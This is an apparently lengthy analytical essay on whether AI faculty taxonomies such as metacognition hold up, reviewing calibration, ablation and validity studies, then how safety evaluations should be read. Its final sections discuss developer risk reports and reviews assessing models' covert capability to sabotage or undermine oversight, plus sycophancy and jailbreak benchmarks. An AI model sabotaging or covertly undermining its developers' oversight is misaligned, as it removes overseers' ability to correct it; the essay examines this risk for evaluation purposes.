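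Response style looks much more consistent across domains than sensitivity does. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a set of scores is, was 0.92 for the share of wrong answers kept and 0.54 for the battery as a whole. With six domains, these figures imply average correlations between domains of about 0.66 and 0.16. Similarly, people's overall confidence is more consistent across tasks than their metacognitive efficiency. Cacioli interprets the 0.54 as a sign that monitoring is partly specific to each domain, but deltas based on two or five errors would also produce low correlations.

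Other evidence for the scales is weaker than it looks. Accuracy alone accounted for 3 percent of the differences in delta between models, and adding the share of wrong answers that models kept raised this to 36 percent. Some increase was inevitable because that share is part of the formula for delta. The scales for keeping wrong answers and for betting on them correlated at 0.82, which is unsurprising because they cover the same errors and rely on almost the same question.

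These figures come from the April 2026 version of the paper, which contained a scoring error. That version classed four models as invalid and described DeepSeek-R1 as having inverted monitoring, meaning that it withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones. According to *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the corrected analysis still classes R1 as invalid because it withdrew 95 percent of its right answers. However, R1 made only six errors, too few to tell whether its withdrawals were related to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen's reasoning model are now classed as "indeterminate" for a similar reason.

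Instructions can also change a model's response style. When Servajean and Servajean told models that one of two answers was high-risk if wrong, all three models generally became more reluctant to give it. A withdraw delta measured with one prompt therefore reflects a threshold that another prompt could change.

### Evidence from individual questions

In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) argues from individual answers, mainly those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than from factor analysis. The study tested only eight models on five tasks, which Oliveira considers too few for factor analysis to validate anything.

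On the first task, models answered 24 questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Flash had the highest score of the eight models (88 out of 100), and its confidence had a rank correlation of 0.55 with whether its answers were right. On another task, models answered 12 factual questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Flash rated its confidence at 100 on 11 questions and 95 on the other, and had the lowest score (41). Oliveira concludes that a model can adjust its confidence well within one task and fail to do so in another.

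The audit of the 12 answers provides a check on this conclusion. The automatic scorer marked four of them wrong, but two of those were correct answers in slightly different words, such as Flash's "Lord Ismay" where the key had "Hastings Ismay". The score is based on the squared gap between confidence and correctness, with penalties for models that barely vary their confidence. By the published formula, Flash's score before penalties should be about 67, though Oliveira reports 60. Counting the two answers as correct would raise the 67 to 83, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 88.

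The penalties, which lowered Flash's score by about 26 points, would still apply, so roughly 16 of the 47 points between its two scores come from the marking errors. This leaves a narrower but still useful finding, that Flash was fully confident in two false answers. A system that sent answers to a human reviewer only when confidence fell below 80 percent would have missed both.

Two real errors are again too few to measure sensitivity. The tasks also use different confidence scales, which can affect the result. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compared metacognitive sensitivity under different scale designs. Cacioli reports that more than 78 percent of responses on a 0 to 100 scale in that study fell on three round numbers. Flash might have varied its confidence more if the second task had also used a scale from 1 to 10.

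Item-level evidence can show that one model behaves inconsistently, but showing that two abilities are separate requires a pattern across models. In Oliveira's published scores, the two confidence tasks correlate at −0.52 across the eight models (95% CI −0.90 to 0.29). The first task has a rank correlation of −0.35 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the second has one of 0.71, though both figures are very uncertain. Part of the second correlation probably comes from how the task is scored, because a model that states high confidence scores better when it knows more answers.

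### Games that require self-knowledge

A model's confidence ratings can reflect how people write about confidence in the text it learned from. To avoid this, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts methods from animal research that require the subject to act on its uncertainty.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or delegate it to a teammate whose record it has been shown. A model with accurate metacognition should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman tested each model on the questions beforehand and measured whether its decisions matched its earlier results. Because a model could do well by judging how hard a question looks, the analysis controlled for features such as topic and length. For some models, it also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

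Many models still showed a statistically significant relationship, but the highest partial correlation across all models and four question sets was only 0.3. Newer models tended to do better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to outperform both the model and its teammate working alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets. OpenAI's models usually delegated too rarely, which again looks like response style.

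The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed models a question they had answered earlier, told them their answer was wrong without revealing what it was, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. For comparison, Ackerman used a neutral prompt in which the earlier answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than under the neutral prompt, but even the best did so only about half as much as they should have.

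Different models did well in the two games. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both question sets in the Second Chance Game that other strategies, such as choosing at random, could not explain. Ackerman concludes that anticipating an answer is a separate skill from judging whether it will be right, and a rarer one. This is plausible, but Ackerman did not report a correlation between the games across models, and the weak effects in each game would make a low correlation hard to interpret.

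### Does metacognition differ from accuracy?

The clearest evidence that metacognition is separate from general ability comes from training. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers from GPT-4.1 mini to each training question to measure their consistency. They then trained the model to state its confidence as the accuracy that usually went with that level of consistency. On new questions from the training subjects, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose by 0.17 on average. Accuracy changed by only 0.01, so the gain can't have come from knowing more answers.

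In Cacioli's study of four small models, raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, lowered accuracy in all four. In three of them, the model's confidence remained about as good a predictor of whether its answers were correct.

In ordinary comparisons between models, though, accuracy and sensitivity are harder to separate. Cacioli collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. AUROC rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 in Opus 4.5. To see why, Cacioli looked at the questions each older model confidently answered wrong. The newer Gemma got 83 percent of these right, but was about as confident as before in its remaining errors. The newer Opus corrected only 35 percent, but lowered its confidence in the remaining errors by 7.9 points on average. Gemma's AUROC therefore rose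 mainly because the model became more accurate, and only Opus clearly improved at lowering its confidence when it was wrong.

Greater ability can also make a simple shortcut for predicting accuracy more effective. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on held-out topics. But outside the topics closest to the training data, the predictions mostly tracked how strongly a model favoured one answer, whether or not that answer was right. A capable model usually favours the right answer, so this shortcut will work better for it than for a weak model. Its confidence will look more metacognitive, but the shortcut will still miss errors the model makes consistently.

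Confidence may also reflect which questions are hard for everyone. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. After the researchers adjusted for overall performance, a model that said it could answer a question was barely more likely to do better on it than a model that said it couldn't. A model's confidence predicted another model's results about as well as its own results.

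This may be compatible with Ackerman's positive results. Ackerman controlled for how hard questions look and how hard they are for people, but some questions may be hard for language models in particular. A model that had learned to recognize those questions could do well in the Delegate Game without using any information specific to itself.

None of these researchers estimated a general factor from other benchmarks and removed it before comparing measures of metacognition. Hou and colleagues came closest with CogBattery, but most of their models placed the same bet every time. It is therefore still unknown how much of metacognitive sensitivity is separate from general ability, as opposed to from accuracy on the same questions.

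### Do the measures agree with one another?

The most direct comparison suggests that different measures of metacognition don't rank models the same way. Twenty models took both the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery and Cacioli's MMLU test. Cacioli compared the AUROC of their keep-or-withdraw decisions and bets on the battery with the AUROC of their stated confidence on MMLU, and found a rank correlation of 0.00. Three Gemma 3 models passed the battery's validity screen, but their stated confidence on MMLU barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.498 to 0.565). DeepSeek-R1 retracted nearly all its right answers on the battery, but its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769.

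With 20 models, a correlation of 0.00 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.44, so a moderate relationship is possible. Noise in the MMLU scores is unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlation, because AUROC correlated 0.87 between random halves of those questions. Noise in the battery could be the main reason, because some models made very few errors. The two tests also used different questions and response formats, and either difference could have caused the disagreement. To find out which, researchers would have to use both formats on the same questions.

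Sensitivity doesn't divide clearly by subject area either. Cacioli sorted the MMLU subjects into six groups, such as natural science and humanities. Across models, AUROC scores for two subjects in the same group correlated 0.17 on average, the same as for two subjects in different groups. A model's profile across the six groups was also unreliable. Profiles computed from random halves of the questions correlated only about 0.16.

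Steyvers and colleagues trained some models to rate their confidence in a single answer and others to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Neither kind of training reliably improved performance on the other task, but training on both together produced broader gains. The two tasks may use different signals, or models may have to learn separately how to report the same signal in each task. Even within one task, the token probabilities of the models in CogBattery distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did.

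There is some evidence that results agree across tasks when the format stays the same and the measure corrects for ability. In Servajean and Servajean's three tasks, metacognitive efficiency (the ratio of meta-d′ to d′) did not differ significantly between tasks for GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, although it did for Mistral's model. Three models are too few to show whether models with high efficiency on one task also have high efficiency on others, but a similar study with more models could.

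A metacognition score that is unrelated to accuracy may measure a separate ability, but it may also measure response style or mostly noise. Agreement between different measures of metacognition would favour a separate ability, but so far they agree too little to establish that metacognition is a single faculty.

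## What evidence other than correlations between models could settle the question?

The most informative evidence would come from experiments in which researchers change one ability in a model and measure which others change with it. Only a few such experiments have been run, and hardly any on metacognition or executive function. A taxonomy can also gain support if researchers can use it to predict how models will do on new questions or in real work.

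Correlations between models can't replace such experiments, because developers improve many abilities at once. Suppose a developer releases four models, each with more training in both planning and error detection than the last. Researchers then make two separate changes to the fourth model.

| Model | Planning | Error detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 55 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 65 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 75 |
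| Model 4 | 80 | 85 |
| Model 4 with extra planning training | 90 | 85 |
| Model 4 with certain weights disabled | 80 | 60 |

The four released models' scores on planning and error detection correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis would find a single ability. But the extra training improves only planning, and disabling the weights harms only error detection, so the two abilities depend on at least partly different mechanisms. Their scores rose together because the developer worked on both.

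Uncorrelated scores also don't show that two tasks depend on different mechanisms, since both could depend on one that works equally well in every model.

### Three accounts of validity

How much correlations can prove also depends on what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity. In Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations. In Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, evaluators must justify each interpretation and use of a score. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

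Freiesleben applies these ideas to reasoning, but they also lead to different tests of metacognition. On the nomological account, metacognition is real in models if tests of it relate to other tests as the theory predicts. Stated confidence, bets and decisions to withdraw an answer should correlate with one another, and more weakly with tests of knowledge. By this standard, the evidence for metacognition is poor so far, since Cacioli found no correlation between models' stated confidence on one test and their decisions on another.

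The inferential account is about particular uses of a score. For example, a hospital might want a doctor to check a model's answers whenever the model's confidence is below 80 percent. The hospital would need evidence that, on its own cases, the model is rarely wrong above that threshold and the remaining errors are tolerable. It could have this evidence even if no general metacognitive faculty existed.

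On the causal account, researchers would need to find an internal state that tracks whether an answer is right and produces the model's confidence. They could then alter that state while keeping the answer the same, and see whether the model's ratings, bets and withdrawals all changed.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, rather than to behave in ways that resemble it. Research on models' internal mechanisms has mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as addition. He also thinks it would be too strict to stop talking about capabilities until the mechanisms are found, because the words help people describe and predict what models do. He objects that the inferential account says little about what a construct means, and notes that even Kane thought theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

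Borsboom gives the best reply: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben answers that real causal structures would produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. But a real mechanism that works equally well in all models need not produce correlations between them.

Freiesleben also recommends that researchers often doubt the benchmark first when results conflict with the network. This is reasonable while benchmarks are poor, but it could let a mistaken taxonomy survive repeated failed predictions.

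He points out that researchers can easily run many more tests on a model than on a person, which makes it practical to build a detailed network. Researchers can also retrain a model, disable part of it and repeat the same test, so Borsboom's causal account may be easier to apply to models than to people. The two accounts are compatible, since a network can specify what metacognition should relate to and experiments can check whether one mechanism is responsible.

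### Rating what each question requires

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start by rating the demands of individual questions. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, including three for metacognition, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A nineteenth rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

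GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They then find the demand level at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average accuracy from 62 percent to below 40 percent, but its estimated ability would stay the same. The estimate uses only that model's answers, so it doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

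Zhou and colleagues then trained a statistical model on the 19 ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a question correctly. They compared it with two methods that use the question's text. The table shows the average AUC for each method, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
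|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A Llama model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings had the biggest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where evaluators most need predictions, but they worked less well there for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

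Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88 percent on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, 0.88 is the AUC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and the AUC on unfamiliar benchmarks is 0.83. An AUC is not a percentage of correct predictions, so the 88 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers calculated it.

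Good predictions show that the ratings contain useful information, but not that the 18 scales correspond to 18 abilities. Six of the ratings predicted success about as well as all 19. The ability estimates can also overlap, because the questions used to estimate one ability include some that demand just as much of another. If most questions that require a lot of metacognition also require a lot of logic, a model that is good at logic will get a high metacognition score. That score wouldn't show whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

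ADeLe helps explain why tests with the same name give different results. According to Microsoft, one model can score above 90 percent on a "reasoning" test with low demands and below 15 percent on a more demanding one. Such results support the narrow point that evaluators shouldn't compare two reasoning scores without comparing the tests' demands. They are weaker evidence on whether AI can reason, although Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents them as resolving that debate.

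### Disabling parts of a model

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tested what benchmarks depend on by disabling parts of three small open models. They worked in three steps:

1. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and contextual recall, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each.
2. For each ability, they estimated how much each of the model's weights affected its performance on those questions. They set the most important 1.024 percent to zero, leaving the attention layers alone because damage there made the model incoherent.
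3. They ran the original and altered models on ten ordinary benchmarks and calculated how much of the score above chance each change removed.

The formula for the third step is:

impact = (original score − altered score) / (original score − chance score)

Kim and colleagues found that every benchmark depended on several abilities and that its name was a poor guide to which ones. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on temporal and commonsense reasoning and only modestly on deduction. Disabling the weights for long-term knowledge slightly raised LogiQA scores. A simple programming benchmark depended on nearly all ten abilities.

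These findings assume that the disabled weights really do correspond to the named abilities, and some of the published scores cast doubt on this. Disabling the "quantitative reasoning" weights in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 77.3 to 74.2 percent. It lowered the score on a set of general factual questions from 17.9 to 13.6 percent. Chance is zero on both, so the impacts are:

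(77.3 − 74.2) / 77.3 ≈ 0.04

(17.9 − 13.6) / 17.9 ≈ 0.24

Relative to the original score, the loss was six times as large on factual questions as on mathematics. Answering factual questions may require some quantitative reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that these weights have a broader function, or that factual recall is easily disrupted.

Ten human experts matched the sampled questions to the intended abilities 92.2 percent of the time. This supports the labels on the questions, but it doesn't show that the model answers each type of question with a separate set of weights. If the model does, disabling the weights it uses for quantitative questions should harm its performance on those questions much more than on the other nine types.

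Neither metacognition nor executive function was among the ten abilities. Researchers could test them by looking for what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. For metacognition, disabling one set of weights would make a model's confidence a worse guide to its errors without reducing its accuracy, and disabling another set would reduce its accuracy without changing how well its confidence tracked its errors. Together, these results would be hard to explain by general damage or by one task being harder.

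### Changing how long a model reasons

A less invasive experiment is to vary reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions came in groups of four similar ones. On the main score, a model passed a group only if it answered all four questions correctly on all four attempts at each.

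Lowering the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its score on mathematical and algorithmic tasks from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, but its score on vision tasks only fell from 69.9 to 66.8 percent. Differences in size or training data can't explain this contrast, because all the scores come from the same model.

The strict scoring makes small differences in accuracy look large. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, single-answer accuracy would only have to fall from about 99.8 to 96.3 percent for the score to fall from 97.5 to 55.1 percent. But the same scoring applied to the vision tasks, so it doesn't explain why reasoning effort mattered so much less there.

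This is good evidence that visual perception and symbolic work depend on partly different processes in this model. If a model misreads an image at the start, more reasoning may not recover the missing detail. Evidence of the opposite effect would also help, such as sharper images improving the vision scores without changing the mathematics scores.

The size of the effect also varies between models. Across all tasks, GPT-6 Astra lost 2.5 points at low effort, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost between 18 and 20. The experiment also separates perception from reasoning, which are much easier to distinguish than reasoning and executive function.

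In ADeLe's results, ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better on logic, quantitative reasoning and social reasoning. If size and reasoning training improve different abilities, those abilities are probably separate to some extent. However, these comparisons were between different models, and the social reasoning result rests on only about 300 questions.

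Models' errors on Humanity's First Exam are also a reason for caution in naming skills, because the details of a question can evidently matter more than the skill it is supposed to test. Each group of four questions was meant to test one narrow skill, so a model that lacked the skill should have failed several of them. But among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the groups with any failed attempt had failures on just one question. Different models often failed the same one. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few problems.

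### Predicting performance at work

Benchmark scores should also predict something outside the benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that also publishes an index combining many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on the index, but Astra scored 65 percent on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

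The models' predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, did not show this gap. Both averaged 65 percent on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They were also close on the index, where Astra led by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The index scores therefore roughly matched how the earlier pair compared at work, but did not reflect a large difference between the later pair.

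Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round had only 11 tasks, which is a reason for caution. If the difference between two models' scores varied across those tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the average difference would be about 17 points, so a 17-point gap would be only just distinguishable from chance.

Even a reliable gap would not show which faculty was responsible. Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. This could equally come from poor metacognition, weak subject knowledge, or training that rewards quick answers. To support a taxonomy, researchers would have to measure the faculties beforehand and show that these measurements predict work performance better than the overall index does. Kearns ran a test of this kind by predicting held-out scores,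 but only within a set of benchmarks.

### A study that could test a taxonomy

In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose adapting Campbell and Fiske's matrix to language models. They treat each answer as a point in a space whose axes might represent economic and social views. They define nine existing metrics as distances or spreads in that space, and group most of them under three traits: instability, position and coverage of different viewpoints. They model each observed value as the sum of a trait effect, a method effect and random error.

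If a model's answers change when someone translates a question but not when someone paraphrases it, the problem is probably specific to translation rather than a general instability.

Sakhawat and colleagues' framework doesn't cross traits with methods. It uses paraphrasing and translation only to measure instability, and it uses the methods for position and coverage for nothing else. If scores for two traits differ, we can't tell whether the trait or the method is responsible. Sorting metrics into categories also can't establish Sakhawat and colleagues' claim that the three traits are independent. The framework excludes formal logic, arithmetic and code, where changing a single character can reverse the meaning, so it couldn't test most of the faculties in the AI taxonomies.

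A better study would measure every faculty in every format. For example, it could test metacognition, cognitive flexibility, planning and reasoning, each with multiple-choice questions, written answers and interactive games. Two independently written tests for each combination would give 24 tests and 276 correlations. Of these, 48 would be between tests of the same faculty in different formats, and 72 between tests of different faculties in the same format. The tests would have to be hard enough for every model to make many errors, or the metacognition scores would again depend on a few answers.

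Running 24 tests of 200 questions on one model from each of 30 families would take 144,000 answers, which is feasible. But correlations across 30 models would be imprecise, so the study would also need experiments on individual models. Researchers could take ten open models and make five copies of each, training four on a different faculty each and the fifth on unrelated material as a control. Each copy would train in only one format and then take all 24 tests.

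Comparing copies of the same model removes most differences in size and original training. Suppose confidence training raised metacognition scores by an average of 8 points more than control training, with a standard deviation of 6 points across ten models. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 12 points, so ten models would be enough to detect an effect of this size. The table shows the results expected under different explanations.

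| Evidence | Metacognition is a separate faculty | Only general ability matters | Format matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations after removing general ability | Metacognition tests agree across formats | Little agreement remains | Tests in the same format agree |
| Training on confidence in one format | Metacognition improves in all formats, and reasoning doesn't | Any lasting gain extends to all faculties | Gains stay within the trained format |
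| Disabling weights important for metacognition | Metacognition suffers most, in all formats | All faculties suffer | Tests in one format suffer most |
| Predicting performance on new work | Metacognition scores improve on a general score | They add nothing | They help only with tasks in a similar format |

The same study could test which ability planning should be grouped with. If training on planning improved cognitive flexibility more than reasoning, that would support Google DeepMind's grouping, while a larger improvement in reasoning would support the grouping by Hendrycks and colleagues. The researchers should publish these predictions before collecting the data, so that nobody can rearrange the categories to fit the results.

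Confidence training by Steyvers and colleagues already provides a small part of this evidence. The training improved sensitivity but not accuracy, which counts against general ability as the only explanation. But the gains did not reliably carry over to a second confidence task, which counts against a single metacognitive faculty.

Training experiments may create a separation between capabilities that didn't exist before. Disabling weights in the original models would be a useful check, but outside researchers can do this only with open models, so the results might not apply to the leading closed ones.

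### Do human categories suit machines?

Human faculties may be the wrong place to start, as Tom Sühr and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that Freiesleben cites, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. In the digit-span test, for example, models can copy digits that people have to remember.

Kelly and colleagues found that people and models also struggle with different types of question. Across 19 types, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest types, though people found them easy.

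Some of this reversal may have arisen because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Where models are strong, such questions are probably unusually tricky, which would lower people's scores too. Even a real reversal would show only that people and models are strong in different abilities, not that their abilities divide up differently.

Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models than in people. He still recommends starting with human theories, because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a person. This is a good reason to check that a benchmark's name won't mislead readers, but it isn't evidence that models' abilities are structured like people's.

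Another reply is that a taxonomy can be useful without matching any mechanism. ADeLe's scales have understandable names, and they predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the methods that used the question text directly. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare the scales with equally simple categories derived from models' own errors, which might have predicted better.

How much the mechanism matters depends on how a score will be used. A company choosing between two models for customer service needs categories that predict how well each will do the job. A developer who wants to fix a model's overconfidence needs to know more, such as whether training it to give better confidence ratings will also make it withdraw more of its wrong answers. The developer can't infer this just because both behaviours are called "metacognition".

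## How should safety evaluations that name a faculty be read?

Evaluators often base arguments about risk on faculty scores. They may take a low score to mean that a model can't do something dangerous, an uneven profile to mean that it has a particular weakness, or a higher score on a safety-related faculty to mean that it has become safer. All of these conclusions need further evidence, and how much depends partly on whether the faculty is separate from general ability.

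### When a model seems unable to do something dangerous

A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one. A model that fails may have misread the instructions, struggled with the format or needed a better prompt. It may also be able to reach the same dangerous result with a different ability.

A model can also fail every task on a test by chance. If it fails all 40 tasks on a planning test, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true success rate on such tasks is below about 7 percent. At a rate of 7 percent, it would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

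Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a more careful argument from limited capability. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend, covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally, as of July 2026. It first claims that these models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. A commentary on the report, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, calls this the most important claim, because many later claims rely on the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that there was none.

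METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, reviewed this section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and they considered the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

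This kind of argument holds only while the models stay limited. Some dangerous capabilities clearly rise with general ability. *Safetywashing* found that knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons correlated with general capability at 0.81 to 0.88 across 26 chat models. Planning may also rise with general ability, since it correlated with ordinary question answering in the small study by Momentè and colleagues.

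Even a small general improvement can make a large difference to a long task. According to the commentary, part of Anthropic's case is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. Suppose a harmful plan has ten independent steps. A model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time completes the plan 11 percent of the time. The completion rate rises to 35 percent if the model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, and to 60 percent if it succeeds 95 percent of the time.

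Anthropic's successive reports give a rough idea of how quickly the case can weaken. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible, and extended this assessment to future models within a stated scope. By the following summer, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment low rather than very low, though the two reports may not define the risk the same way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

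Evaluators can also run out of tests that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR could not set an upper limit on its capabilities from these tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead.

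Whether a dangerous ability is separate from general ability affects how such an argument is likely to fail. If the two rise together, evaluators can use progress on ordinary benchmarks to estimate when the argument will expire. If they are separate, general progress won't weaken the argument, but when a developer trains the dangerous ability directly, evaluators won't see it on ordinary benchmarks. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, substantially improved a model's metacognitive sensitivity while its accuracy barely changed. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own argument is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

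### When a profile shows a weakness

A developer who sees a score of 78 for planning and 70 for inhibition might decide to work on inhibition. But the difference between two scores is usually less reliable than either score. Subtracting one from the other removes the ability they share and keeps the errors in both. If the two tests have the same spread and independent errors, the reliability of the difference is

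r_D = (½(r_XX + r_YY) − r_XY) / (1 − r_XY)

Here r_XX and r_YY are the reliabilities of the two tests, and r_XY is the correlation between them across models. With two reliabilities of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.85, the result is

(0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.33

Two-thirds of the variation in the gap between the scores is therefore measurement error, even though each test looks highly reliable on its own. The table shows how the result depends on the correlation between the scores when both reliabilities are 0.90.

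| Correlation between the tests | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0.45 (typical of human ability tests) | 0.82 |
| 0.73 (average among the benchmarks Ilić and Gignac analysed) | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 |

The strong correlations among language-model benchmarks make profiles harder to interpret for models than for people. If scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.85, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is about 9 points, which is larger than the developer's 8-point gap. If the average score across models is the same on both tests, the best estimate of the true gap is a third of the observed one, or less than 3 points.

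The more faculties a profile covers, the more likely it is to show a weakness by chance. If a model were equally good at all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties, and each test had the spread and reliability in this example, measurement error alone would put its highest and lowest scores about 10 points apart on average.

Evaluators can reduce this error more easily than psychologists, because models can answer many more questions than people can. Using four times as many questions of the same kind would raise each test's reliability from 0.90 to about 0.97, and the reliability of the difference between their scores from 0.33 to 0.67. But extra questions don't remove format effects. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, did much worse on NeuroCognition's matrix puzzles when it had to write its answers instead of choosing from a list. An evaluator who compared a multiple-choice planning test with a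 written inhibition test could easily mistake such a gap for a weakness in inhibition.

Some gaps between scores are too large to be noise. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, which reflects a real limitation. For smaller gaps, evaluators should check that the weakness appears in more than one test format before anyone relies on it.

### When a safety score improves

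*Safetywashing* tested whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflect anything besides general capability. The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and standardized each benchmark.
2. They used the first principal component, which accounted for 71 percent of the variation, as a measure of each model's general capability.
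3. They calculated the rank correlation between this measure and each safety benchmark, scoring the benchmarks so that higher always meant safer.

The table gives some of the results.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer in a conversation | 0.79 |
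| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

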